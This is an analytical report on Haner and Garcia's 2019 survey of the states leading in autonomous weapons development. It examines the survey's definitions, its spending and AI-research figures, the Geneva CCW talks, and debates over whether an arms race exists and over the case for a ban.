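# Haner and Garcia's 2019 survey of the leading states in autonomous weapons development

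## The article and the debate it entered in 2019

*The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (2019) surveys the states furthest ahead in developing autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The political scientists Justin Haner and Denise Garcia published it in the journal *Global Policy* (volume 10, issue 3, pages 331 to 337), which dates it 29 September 2019. By then governments had discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for five years without agreeing on any binding rule.

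In the abstract, Haner and Garcia argue that autonomous weapons are advancing rapidly with too little public debate or accountability. They say oversight matters because the technology will probably spread fast, help terrorists, strengthen authoritarian rulers and undermine the democratic peace (the tendency of democracies not to fight one another), and because it is open to bias, hacking and malfunction. They name the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the top competitors in what they call an arms race. The warning and the ranking are independent, so a reader could doubt that South Korea belongs in the top five and still worry about hacking, or accept the ranking and reject the ban that Haner and Garcia go on to propose.

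Haner's research page, *Organizing Peace*, has the article's abstract and a supplement on Japan, Israel and India, *The Dark Horses in the Lethal AI Arms Race*, which was left out of the article because of the journal's word limit. The most detailed freely available account of the article's body is a Spanish summary by Díaz (2021), posted under the article's title on a website of the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM). This report takes the article's figures from that summary, so any confusion between millions and billions could be Díaz's error rather than Haner and Garcia's.

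Haner was a doctoral candidate at Northeastern University in Boston when the article came out. He had served as a US Army infantry officer from 2012 to 2016, and for part of that time led 44 American and South Korean soldiers sixteen miles south of the Demilitarized Zone. His curriculum vitae at Brown University, *Justin K. Haner, Ph.D*, also lists a research post in 2018 and 2019 in which he compiled data on lethal uses of AI, presumably the groundwork for the survey. The survey is the only journal article on weapons in his list of publications, and he has since moved to other subjects. In 2021 he and Rob Knake published a statistical study of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). They found that technical fixes such as patching software consistently did more good than educating users. His dissertation, for which he trained a model to classify nearly 80,000 treaties signed since 1648,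 won the American Political Science Association's Waltz award in 2024.

Garcia, a professor at Northeastern University, had been in the debate for much longer. The university's *Denise Garcia* records that she sat on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, from 2017 to 2022, and that she has testified on the subject at the United Nations. One of her earlier essays in Foreign Affairs is titled "The Case Against Killer Robots: Why the United States Should Ban Them". She is also vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics that belongs to the campaign for a ban. Garcia, at least, therefore favoured a ban before she and Haner compared any countries, though this does not make their country figures wrong.

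### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No treaty defines an autonomous weapon. Under the functional definition above, a weapon is autonomous if it both selects a target and uses force against it by itself, however simple its software. Rosert and Sauer observed in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an article in the same issue, that this definition was gaining acceptance among scholars and diplomats, partly because the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had both adopted it.

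The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a flying weapon that waits over an area and dives on a target when it finds one. The Harpy looks for radar signatures, and no person approves the specific radar it attacks. Rosert and Sauer call it probably the best example of an autonomous weapon that already exists. Israel is one of the three countries that Haner and Garcia left out for lack of space.

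The functional definition does not require artificial intelligence, as Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) state explicitly in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*. But Haner and Garcia's abstract describes autonomous weapons as technologies "which rely on artificial intelligence". The difference matters in a survey of who is ahead, because a country could field many autonomous weapons of an older type with little AI research behind them, or lead the world in AI papers and field none.

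A remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper falls outside the definition because its ground crew picks the target and fires, even if the aircraft flies much of its route on autopilot. Garcia had already treated armed drones and autonomous weapons as separate technologies with separate legal problems in *Future arms, technologies, and international law* (2016).

Decision-support systems, which analyse data or propose targets while a person decides on the attack, also fall outside it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) cites Israel's reported use of such software to inform targeting decisions. Some participants in the Geneva debate think these systems raise much the same legal and ethical concerns and belong in the same talks, but the talks have historically dealt with weapons that select and engage targets themselves.

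Automatic air-defence guns are harder to classify. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on American warships can detect an incoming missile and fire without a human ordering that shot. Read literally, the definition covers it. Rosert and Sauer put the Patriot missile system, which can also fire without human input, in a "gray area", and explain that they are concerned about autonomous targeting spreading into offensive uses, not about these older machines. People usually separate the two by setting, since a gun of this kind defends a ship or a base against fast-moving objects and its crew knows roughly what will come at it. That distinction is sensible, but it is based on how people use the gun, not on the definition. Anyone who compares countries has to decide whether to count such defensive systems, which armed forces have operated for decades.

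A person is *in the loop* if they must approve each attack, as a Reaper crew must. A person is *on the loop* if they supervise the weapon and can stop it, like the operator of an air-defence system in automatic mode. After launch, a Harpy has no one in or on the loop. A weapon with a person on the loop can still be autonomous, since it will attack if the supervisor does nothing.

Both phrases probably make the human role sound larger than it is. Bode and colleagues point out that operators often have only a time-limited veto, and that studies of air-defence crews found their role becoming both minimal and more complicated. They argue that for control to be meaningful, an operator must understand how the system picks targets, know what is going on around it, and be able to question its output. Outsiders also find it difficult to tell which mode a weapon was in. In March 2021 a UN panel suggested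 that Turkish Kargu-2 loitering munitions had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive maintained that the drone cannot attack unless an operator pushes a button, and the public evidence has not settled the question.

### The Geneva talks up to 2019

The forum for these arguments was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Bode (2019), in *Norm-making and the Global South*, counted 125 states parties. The parties held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), the United Nations' name for what campaigners call killer robots. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has handled the subject since 2017. The group is open to every party to the treaty and to observers. It decides by consensus,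 so a single state can block a decision. The Arms Control Association, in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, blames this rule for the group's slow progress.

The first five years produced a list of eleven guiding principles. The group agreed on ten of them in 2018 and one more in 2019, and the states parties endorsed the full list at their meeting of 13 to 15 November 2019, about six weeks after Haner and Garcia's article appeared. The principles are not binding. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, reproduces them in full. Under the principles, international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, applies to autonomous weapons as to any others, and humans stay responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principle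 added in 2019 is that the interaction of humans and machines should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with the law. In another, states undertook only to consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists when they develop or buy new weapons. Haner and Garcia raise all three risks in their abstract. Article 36 (2019), a British group that campaigns on weapons, noted that the 2019 version added a single paragraph to the 2018 list.

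States disagreed widely about what to do next. Bode counted 28 that supported a preventive ban, nearly all of them from the Global South. France and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration that might lead to a code of conduct. Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States held that existing law was enough. Russia and the United States, two of the five leaders on Haner and Garcia's list, therefore opposed any new treaty. China supported a ban under a narrow definition of the weapons concerned, which Bode and colleagues call "qualified" support.

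Consensus also let these states influence wording and procedure, and Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin give several examples from 2019. The American delegation, which prefers "human judgement", had the stand-alone phrase "human control" removed from the group's final report. At a late-night session in August, the Russian delegation frustrated the others by insisting that autonomy was not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons. Almost every state wanted the group to meet for thirty days over the following two years. Russia alone pressed for twenty, citing the treaty's poor finances, and the parties settled on ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021.

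Campaigners and some delegations had begun to suggest that, if the group made no major progress by 2021, the subject could move to the UN General Assembly or to a separate process like the one that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin doubted that this would work without a state willing to lead and pay for it, and could not yet see which state that would be.

### The other articles in the issue

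Haner and Garcia's survey was the first of eight articles in a special section on "The Autonomisation of Weapons Systems". Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss edited the section, and in their *Introduction to the Special Section* (2019) they asked for more empirical and theoretical research on what AI means for international security.

*The Role of Civilian Innovation* (Verbruggen, 2019) is the companion piece most relevant to the survey. Verbruggen thinks commercial AI is harder to adapt for weapons than people on both sides of the argument tend to assume, because defence and technology firms do business differently and have few personal ties, many civilian engineers refuse military work, and armed forces have to rework civilian products to meet their own standards. Haner and Garcia, by Díaz's account, expect falling costs to make autonomous weapons affordable for both states and armed groups,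 and they count a country's AI companies and researchers among its strengths. If Verbruggen is right, counting these companies and researchers measures a country's potential, much of which may never be used in weapons.

Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, criticized "meaningful human control", the idea behind the limited consensus in Geneva, complaining that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". She compared the concept with how armed forces already plan and carry out attacks, and concluded that it was neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. In an earlier post for the ICRC, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), she used a targeting mission to question whether an operator who directly controls a weapon has as much control as people suppose.

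Bode studied who spoke at the Geneva meetings and attended two of them. Five supporters of a ban contributed to the debate in 2014 and eighteen in 2018. States of the Global South took the lead, working closely with campaign groups, whereas Western states like Norway and Canada had led earlier campaigns, such as those against landmines and cluster munitions.

Rosert and Sauer wanted a ban but disliked the main argument for it, which is that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. They agreed that machines could not do so, but worried that better technology might one day answer the objection, and that it implies there is nothing wrong with machines killing soldiers. They proposed basing the case on human dignity instead, arguing that a machine that kills reduces its victim, soldier or civilian, to a data point. They answered the objection that the victim is dead either way by arguing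 that a society that kills like this loses touch with humanitarian norms, because nobody carries the burden of the act. Better technology might also answer some of Haner and Garcia's reasons for oversight, particularly bias and malfunction.

The remaining articles in the special section dealt with emerging norms on the use of force, coalition air warfare and activist networks, so only Haner and Garcia compared the leading states side by side. In May 2019 the Dutch peace organisation PAX published a similar country-by-country report, *State of AI*, which also called for a ban. Axios quoted its finding of "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race" in *Avoiding the AI weapons race* (2019). PAX covered seven states: the United States, China, Russia, South Korea, Israel, Britain and France. Haner and Garcia also covered the first four, but they left out Israel and counted Britain and France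 as part of the European Union.

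## How the article ranks the leading states, and on what figures

Haner and Garcia compare the five competitors on three criteria: what each has done specifically to build autonomous weapons, its general capacity and record in making advanced weapons hardware, and its AI expertise for the software, which covers papers, patents, companies, researchers and investment. They report no scores or weights and give only the United States a definite position, as the leader, so the ranking is closer to a list with a separate case for each competitor. They describe China as the strongest rising competitor and South Korea as the leader in sentry guns, and say the European Union could one day dominate if its members pooled their efforts.

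The defence budgets are the easiest figures to check, and they are close to SIPRI's. Tian, Fleurant and colleagues (2019) put American military spending at $649 billion and China's at an estimated $250 billion in *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2018*, SIPRI's annual fact sheet. The article gives the same figure for China. Haner and Garcia give the European Union $281 billion, close to the roughly $282 billion left after subtracting Norway and Switzerland from SIPRI's combined $294 billion for Western and Central Europe. Their figure for South Korea, $41 billion, is slightly below SIPRI's $43.1 billion. They are also right that the United States outspends the other four competitors combined, though the margin is small, since those four spend about $636 billion in total.

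A defence budget also pays for wages, fuel and tanks, so it shows only what a country could afford to spend on autonomous weapons. The figures that are supposed to measure autonomy or AI directly are much less reliable.

### The United States and China

Haner and Garcia put US investment in autonomous weapons research at $4 billion by 2010 and $18 billion by 2020. The $18 billion figure probably comes from a budget request with a broader purpose. According to the trade publication Inside Defense, the Pentagon asked for $3.6 billion in fiscal year 2017, and $18 billion over five years, for its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to stay ahead of rival powers through new technology. More than $6 billion of the five-year total was for classified capabilities.

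AI and autonomy were central to the strategy. PAX quotes Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, calling them its "technological sauce". Rosenberg and Markoff (2016) reported in the New York Times article *The Pentagon’s ‘Terminator Conundrum’* that the United States had put AI at the centre of its defence strategy, "with weapons that can identify targets and make decisions". A request for the whole strategy could therefore easily be mistaken for a figure for autonomous weapons.

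Still, $18 billion is a plausible guess at what the American armed forces spend on autonomy of every kind. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) searched the Pentagon's research budget for several dozen keywords and added up the matching programmes in three ways. Their figures for the army, navy, air force and DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency) sum to between $14 billion and $23 billion for autonomy over fiscal years 2018 to 2020. But the keywords included "algorithm", "predictive" and "unmanned", and the matching programmes range from vehicle navigation to software that sorts intelligence data. Konaev and colleagues advise reading the totals more as a sign of priorities than as sums of money.

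They also found that three quarters of the individual research efforts on autonomy had no AI keyword in their descriptions. This raises doubts about the survey's use of AI expertise as one of its three criteria for progress in autonomous weapons.

Haner and Garcia also cite an estimate that global military spending on autonomous weapons and AI will be $16 billion to $18 billion in 2025. This is consistent with the United States alone reaching $18 billion by 2020 only if the American figure is a total over several years and the global figure is annual.

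Haner and Garcia count two weaknesses against the United States. Only 25% of Americans trust AI, and some companies have refused to develop it for military purposes. In the best-known refusal, Google said after its employees protested that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. PAX notes that Amazon and Microsoft kept working on the project.

Haner and Garcia's case for ranking China among the leading states starts with its defence budget, its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and government pressure on companies to hand technology to the state. They add that Chinese projects attracted about 60% of the world's AI investment between 2013 and 2018, more than twice as much as American projects. The 60% figure matches the *China AI Development Report 2018*, by Tsinghua University in Beijing, which the South China Morning Post covered in the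 summer of 2018.

Other counts of AI funding give quite different results. China Banking News' *China Accounts for 70% of Global Artificial Intelligence Funding* gives the Tsinghua report's figure for China in 2017 alone as $27.7 billion, out of $39.5 billion worldwide. China had only 369 of that year's 1,208 deals, so the average Chinese deal was worth about $75 million and the average deal elsewhere about $14 million. A few very large investments probably explain much of the Chinese lead. For the same year, PAX gives China 48% of the money going to AI start-ups and the United States 38%. The Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese think tank, put the United States ahead. It estimated that American AI companies had raised $37.4 billion in all by 2018 and Chinese ones $27.6 billion, according to the business news site KrASIA. Wuzhen's total for China over all those years is about the same as Tsinghua's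 for 2017 alone.

These counts all add up investments in AI companies and don't measure weapons. Most of these companies sell to businesses and consumers, and, as Verbruggen argued, armed forces find such commercial technology hard to adapt.

Díaz describes China's pool of talented AI researchers as five times smaller than those of the United States and Europe. That ratio holds only for top researchers. Axios (2018) reported Tsinghua's finding that China had one fifth as many top researchers as the United States, but close to 9% of all AI researchers worldwide, compared with 14% for the United States. China had 18,232 researchers in total and the United States had 28,536, so China's pool was nearly two thirds the size of the American one.

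### Russia

Russia seems to be on the list mainly because of its leaders' stated goals. Haner and Garcia cite President Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. They report that Russia aimed to have autonomous systems guarding its weapons by 2020 and to make 30% of its combat power partly or fully autonomous by 2030. The 2030 target is loose because it includes partly autonomous systems. A remotely operated vehicle that can steer itself along a road might count towards the 30% without being an autonomous weapon.

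Haner and Garcia also say that Russia hopes to take humans out of decisions and will not accept any international rule on the subject. Russia's conduct in Geneva is consistent with the claim about rules, but Russian statements about human control were more mixed. Bendett (2018, *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up*) wrote that the official position stressed the "inadmissibility of loss of meaningful human control", and that the debate seemed to be moving towards keeping a person in the loop for lethal decisions.

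Bendett's article is probably also the source of the $12.5 million a year that Russia supposedly spent on military AI. He estimated the country's entire annual domestic investment in AI at about 700 million roubles, or $12.5 million, and compared it with the billions that American and Chinese companies were spending. The Brookings Institution then gave the same sum as Russia's spending on AI research. Díaz's summary describes it as military spending, although Bendett's article doesn't say how much of the money was military.

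The figure for Russian AI spending was also going out of date by the time *Global Policy* published the survey. The American Foreign Policy Council in Washington later published an article on a new Russian plan for 2019 to 2021. The plan's three main AI items total about $719 million, or some $240 million a year.

A further problem is that Díaz gives $12.5 million as 0.01% of the American AI budget, which would make that budget $125 billion, nearly a fifth of everything the United States spent on its armed forces in 2018. Against the article's own $18 billion, $12.5 million is about 0.07%. Since the $18 billion covers several years and the $12.5 million only one, a fairer comparison is with the $3.6 billion requested for 2017, which gives 0.35%. The Brookings Institution puts the Pentagon's yearly unclassified research on AI and related fields at $7.4 billion, which gives 0.17%. Russia was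 far behind on any of these figures, but the two yearly American figures are about 300 to 600 times the Russian one, not 10,000 times.

The summary gives Russia's 2021 budget for military robots as 346 billion, apparently in dollars. This number also cannot be right, since Tian and colleagues put Russia's entire military spending in 2018 at $61.4 billion. The figure may be in roubles, which would make it about $6 billion at the exchange rate Bendett used, or it may be $346 million. Díaz could have introduced either error when condensing the article. The condensing could also explain the statement that Russia tries to spend as much as China, when it spent about a quarter as much.

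Russia is the weakest of the five on AI expertise. Konaev and Dunham (2020), in *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018*, concluded that it trailed the United States and China in hardware, data, talent and investment. Its weapons are a better reason to count it among the leading states. PAX describes the KUB, a loitering munition that the arms maker Kalashnikov unveiled in February 2019. The KUB flies to coordinates or towards a target image. PAX also describes the Okhotnik, a heavy strike drone then in development, although reports said that a person would have to approve its use of weapons.

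### South Korea and the European Union

South Korea has the most concrete evidence of the five because it includes a product with foreign buyers, while much of the evidence on the other four consists of budgets and plans. DoDAAM, a South Korean company, makes the Super aEgis II, a long-range sentry turret that can detect, track and attack targets by itself. Haner and Garcia report sales to the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, but these sales do not show that any buyer lets the turret fire without a person's approval. The turret is also a fixed gun that guards a place, so it is similar to the defensive systems that people in the Geneva debate disagree about counting as autonomous weapons.

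Haner and Garcia connect South Korea's interest in such machines with its slowing population growth, which leaves gaps in both factories and the army. The country has the highest concentration of robots in the world. Its AI research is more modest, with about $1 billion in funding, 70,000 patents, more than 50,000 papers and just over 2,000 experts. Those experts make up about 1% of the 204,575 that Tsinghua counted worldwide.

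Haner and Garcia credit the European Union with 425,000 AI papers, 233,000 patents and the largest pool of AI researchers, but these totals do not come from a single programme. They name France, Germany, Sweden, Italy and the United Kingdom as developers of autonomous military robots, but Austria had joined the campaign against killer robots and many members were undecided. The European Parliament wanted humans to keep control over lethal decisions. The Union's claim to be a leader therefore depends on whether its members can combine their expertise through the new European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development.

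Díaz's summary ranks both the United States and the European Union first in AI papers and in researchers. Both rankings could be right for researchers if the United States is compared with single countries and the Union is counted as a whole. In the Tsinghua data, the United States has more researchers than any other country, but the Union's 28 members could together have more, since Germany and Britain alone had over 17,000. The same explanation fails for papers because the United States was behind China. Tsinghua counted 327,034 papers from the United States between 1997 and 2017, and 369,588 from China. The Union's 425,000 would put it ahead of both, though that total counts a paper written jointly in Paris and Berlin twice if it was reached by adding up national figures. AI Index (2018), an annual report on the field, also had Europe as the largest source of AI papers in 2017, with 28%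 of the world total against 17% for the United States.

Patent rankings also vary. The summary ranks the United States first and the European Union second, but China IP News' *China Busiest in Mapping AI Patents*, which also draws on the Tsinghua report, puts China slightly ahead of the United States and Japan.

The number of papers is also a poor measure of their quality. Haner and Garcia report that China published twice as many AI papers as the United States from 2011 to 2015. The likely source is Times Higher Education's *Which countries and universities are leading on AI research?* (2017), which gives about 41,000 Chinese papers and 25,500 American ones, a ratio of 1.6. In the same data, China ranked 34th in the world and the United States fourth for how often other researchers cited their papers, adjusted for subject and year.

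### Israel and the other omissions

Israel, the maker of the Harpy, is not one of the five. Haner and Garcia put it in the "dark horses" supplement on *Organizing Peace*, along with India and Japan. The supplement's title suggests that they regarded these countries as outsiders that might still do well. The journal's word limit explains why the list had to stop somewhere, but not why it includes South Korea rather than any of these three.

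The table compares South Korea with some of the states that don't have their own place in the ranking. The spending figures come from Tian and colleagues. The AI counts come from Tsinghua, as China Banking News reported them, except for South Korea's, which come from Haner and Garcia and may cover different years. A dash means these sources give no figure.

| Country | Military spending, 2018 (US$ billion) | AI papers, 1997–2017 | AI experts, 2017 |
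|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 649 | 327,034 | 28,536 |
| China | 250 (estimate) | 369,588 | 18,232 |
| India | 66.5 | – | 17,384 |
| Russia | 61.4 | – | – |
| United Kingdom | 50.0 | 96,536 | 7,998 |
| Germany | 49.5 | 85,587 | 9,441 |
| Japan | 46.6 | 94,112 | – |
| South Korea | 43.1 | over 50,000 | over 2,000 |
| Israel | 15.9 | – | – |

India spent more on its armed forces than Russia or South Korea and had almost as many AI experts as China. Japan also spent more than South Korea and published nearly twice as many AI papers. Both would rank above South Korea on military spending and AI research alone, so the survey must have included South Korea because of its Super aEgis II. That is a sensible reason to include a country in a survey of autonomous weapons, but it applies at least as well to Israel, which has the Harpy.

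Israel does badly on national totals because it is small, but its AI industry was large for the country's size. The industry had more than 950 active start-ups in September 2018, according to PAX, and raised up to $2 billion in 2017. Israel's innovation agency nevertheless warned that the country was falling behind.

PAX, which gave Israel a full chapter, chose seven states because they were "among those most heavily involved in AI development", especially for military purposes. It described each state's policy, weapons projects and position at the United Nations but did not rank them. Because so much technical information is secret, PAX said it would draw no conclusions from the levels of autonomy that governments and companies claimed. This approach is more cautious than Haner and Garcia's but less helpful for judging which state is ahead.

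### How far the method can be trusted

Any ranking in 2019 had to use some indirect evidence, because governments do not publish how autonomous their weapons are. A large defence budget and many AI researchers do make a country better placed to build such weapons, but these indirect measures can outweigh the direct ones. A state could rank high because of its chatbot companies and university papers even if its armed forces insisted on a person in the loop for every attack. Conversely, a state could build an older autonomous weapon like the Harpy with very little of what these measures count.

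The opinion figures are even weaker evidence. Haner and Garcia treat China's 70% approval of AI as an advantage and the United States' 25% trust in it as a handicap. Yet South Korea has the lowest figure of the three, at 17%, and is still one of the strongest competitors. The polls also asked about AI in general, and people may well feel differently about a sentry gun than about a shopping assistant.

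Comparing a bloc with single states also skews the result. The European Union had no army of its own, and each of its 28 governments decided what to buy. Its place in the budget table depended heavily on Britain, which was already leaving. Without Britain's $50 billion, the Union's total falls from $281 billion to $231 billion, less than China's. Treating Europe as a unit has some merit, since its companies do build weapons together. PAX describes one such project, the nEUROn, an experimental combat drone led by France with partners in Spain, Italy, Sweden, Greece and Switzerland. However, Switzerland is not in the Union, and Britain had its own experimental drone, the Taranis. If joint projects are the reason for counting countries together, each group should consist of the countries that share a project.

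The United States and China would probably head the list under any reasonable choice of measures, but the other three places depend much more on that choice. If existing weapons counted for more, Israel would join the list and the European Union would look doubtful as a single competitor. India and Japan would have a better claim than South Korea if research and money counted for more.

Counting the weapons themselves would have been more direct. Konaev and colleagues cite at least 154 weapon systems worldwide that already used autonomous functions for some part of targeting, from identifying a target to, in some cases, attacking it. Sorting such a list by country would also be difficult, since many of those systems only help a human operator aim.

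## The argument from an arms race to a ban

Haner and Garcia close their survey by calling for a ban on killer robots. Step by step, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The leading states are in an arms race to develop autonomous weapons.
2. Falling costs will spread the weapons to other states and to armed groups, which will use them for terrorism.
3. The weapons will strengthen authoritarian rulers and weaken the democratic peace.
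4. They will sometimes fail or hit the wrong people, because of bias, hacking or malfunction.
5. States should therefore ban them by treaty. Since the United States is unlikely to act under its "America First" policy, the European Union should lead.

Haner and Garcia use the arms race mainly to show that a ban is urgent. The harms from autonomous weapons would be reasons for a ban even if only one country were building them.

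### Is it an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, driven by competition between them. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%. Scharre cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

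That figure is a share, not a growth rate, so it bears on Wallace's question only indirectly. It does show that AI spending was too small to push total military spending into Wallace's range, since doubling the $5 billion in a year would have raised the whole budget by only 0.7%. But states can also race in one kind of weapon, as Britain and Germany did with warships before 1914, and spending on one kind can grow very fast from a low base. Haner and Garcia's figures for American autonomous weapons research, $4 billion by 2010 and $18 billion by 2020, would mean growth of about 16% a year if both were annual sums. They probably aren't, since the $18 billion looks like a five-year request for a broader strategy. Without a reliable yearly series for autonomous weapons spending, in the United States or in China, neither side can settle this dispute with spending figures.

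Scharre still held this view in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He cited a slightly later Bloomberg estimate of about 1% of the defence budget and said that this was "not even a priority". He sees an "adoption competition" between the United States and China. He argues that both will have roughly the same AI and that a lead of six to twelve months means nothing to a military five or ten years behind the frontier. He expects the advantage to go to whichever armed forces work out how to use the technology. If he is right, the papers, patents and start-ups in Haner and Garcia's survey are a poor guide to who is ahead.

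His other objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than like a missile. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, agree and prefer to call the wider contest an "innovation race", because private companies do much of the work, researchers cooperate across borders, and every country can gain from better AI, whereas an arms race tends to leave both sides no better off. However, they do see elements of a real arms race in autonomous weapons, and they describe China and the United States reacting to each other. China drew on an American road map for its 2017 national AI plan, the Pentagon then drew on Chinese models for its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and a 2020 report for Congress raised the possibility that the United States would develop lethal autonomous weapons if potential adversaries did.

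The exception covers most of Haner and Garcia's argument, because their subject is weapons. It doesn't extend to their use of investment in Chinese AI companies as evidence about the race.

Diehl and Lambach later joined two colleagues for a study of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. According to Schmid, Diehl and Reuter's summary in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, the governments sometimes treated AI as a contest with one winner and sometimes as something from which all could gain, and they wanted growth and status as well as security. The researchers call this a "geopolitical innovation race". An announcement by their research group, PEASEC, titled *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, adds that governments rarely use the opportunities that exist to cooperate across borders. The study leaves out Russia and South Korea and covers AI policy as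 a whole, so it is stronger evidence about how governments talk about AI than about whether they are racing to build weapons.

Other scholars have continued the criticism. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025), a forum in the journal Geopolitics, describes overlapping competitions in areas such as nuclear deterrence and air warfare rather than a single race. Harding (2026) led an anthology that questions the idea of an AI arms race between the United States and China.

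Haner and Garcia have a good reply to the point about spending, much of which is in Scharre's own article. A military that fears falling behind may field a weapon before it has finished testing it, even if its budget is flat. Scharre calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. He also worries about a spiral in speed, in which each side automates more decisions only because the other has done so, until people can no longer follow the fighting. He is willing to call that spiral an arms race in the looser sense that biologists use for predators and prey.

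His main example of cutting corners is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The case shows that armed forces skip tests under time pressure, but also that they can do so without an arms race.

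Scharre disagrees with Haner and Garcia mainly about the effect of using the term "arms race". He wants governments to stop talking about an AI arms race because such talk may persuade others to take shortcuts. He had already argued in a Foreign Affairs article, which CNAS (2019) excerpted five months before the survey appeared, that the perception of a race was the real danger. Schmid and colleagues add that such language leaves little room for optimism about arms control for autonomous weapons. This point is awkward for Haner and Garcia, who put the arms race in their title and want arms control. However, none of these critics measures how much the phrase affects what governments do, and generals presumably have stronger reasons than scholars' wording to worry about their rivals.

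### Cheap weapons and armed groups

Haner and Garcia expect falling production costs to let armed groups, as well as states, obtain autonomous weapons. They cite the Houthis in Yemen, ISIS and Boko Haram, which have adapted drones for terrorism. They think autonomy would appeal to such groups because it makes attacks more precise and lowers the attackers' risk of getting caught. Defenders would have to spend more, since their systems must identify targets reliably.

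International Policy Digest cites Haugstvedt's count of 1,107 drone attacks by violent non-state groups from 2017 to 2023, about 158 a year. Neither the count nor Haner and Garcia's examples shows that any of the drones chose its own target. They do show that armed groups quickly adapt cheap civilian technology, so these groups would probably also use targeting software if they could get it easily.

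Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in an article for the World Economic Forum that open-source AI and light onboard processors are enough to turn a photography drone into a lethal autonomous weapon (Russell, 2022). Once someone has adapted the software, he wrote, there is no practical way to stop it from spreading. He wanted states to agree on measures to prevent armed groups from converting civilian drones in very large numbers.

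How far autonomous weapons spread will depend on their type. A 2024 brief by Monnett for the Geneva Academy separates costly high-end systems from simple ones, and *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, divides them into three groups. The lowest group consists of home-made weapons built from commercial parts, which armed groups could already make. These are the most likely to spread, but they are fragile and individually pose little threat to a modern army. The middle group consists of military products that anyone with enough money can buy. The highest group consists of "boutique" systems that a few countries are developing for very specific purposes, such as attacking part of a rival's nuclear deterrent. These could destabilise relations between states the most, but they are currently unlikely to spread beyond the richest states.

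RUSI also points out that armed forces and armed groups will adopt an autonomous weapon only if it suits their purposes better than what they have, and that advanced conventional weapons are still better in many areas. Haner and Garcia overlook this when they argue from falling costs. A group that can already fly a drone into a target by remote control may see little reason to change, at least until jamming makes remote control difficult.

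A treaty banning autonomous weapons would work least well against the ones terrorists are most likely to use. It could stop governments from buying boutique systems. It could also stop companies from selling finished weapons, which would make it harder for armed groups to get good weapons in large numbers. But it could do very little about a person with a commercial drone and free software. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, argues that the technology's civilian origins make its spread impossible to monitor. That is probably true of software but less true of factories that produce thousands of weapons.

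### Authoritarian rulers and the democratic peace

Haner and Garcia's evidence that autonomous weapons would help authoritarian rulers is mostly about surveillance. They report that about 70 Chinese cities were using social credit systems to shape people's behaviour, and that China had held more than 30 meetings with other countries interested in tools for surveillance and for controlling public opinion. These practices are worrying, but a treaty on weapons would leave all of them in place.

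The connection with weapons is presumably that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and a machine would not. That is plausible and would be a serious reason for a ban, but it is still a prediction. There is also some evidence against the related idea that authoritarian governments will be keener than others to hand decisions to machines. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he often hears this said about China in Washington but rarely hears anything like it from Chinese officers. He said they are sceptical of AI and want people to supervise it, partly because the Chinese system values control from the top. The officers he has talked to deal with foreigners on these subjects and may not be typical.

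The claim about the democratic peace has a clearer mechanism. If voters dislike wars because their own soldiers die in them, replacing soldiers with machines makes wars easier to start. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that this makes offensive war politically easier to wage. They expect more low-level conflicts between equal powers, and these could escalate. Diehl and Lambach, who are otherwise sceptical about the arms race, also expect states to become more willing to use force.

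But the democratic peace holds only between democracies, which have fought plenty of wars against other kinds of state. If war became easier to wage, the most obvious result would be more wars of that kind, and the democratic peace could survive them unchanged. Whether democracies would also fight each other depends on why they don't now. If the reason is shared values or trust in each other's institutions, autonomous weapons would make little difference.

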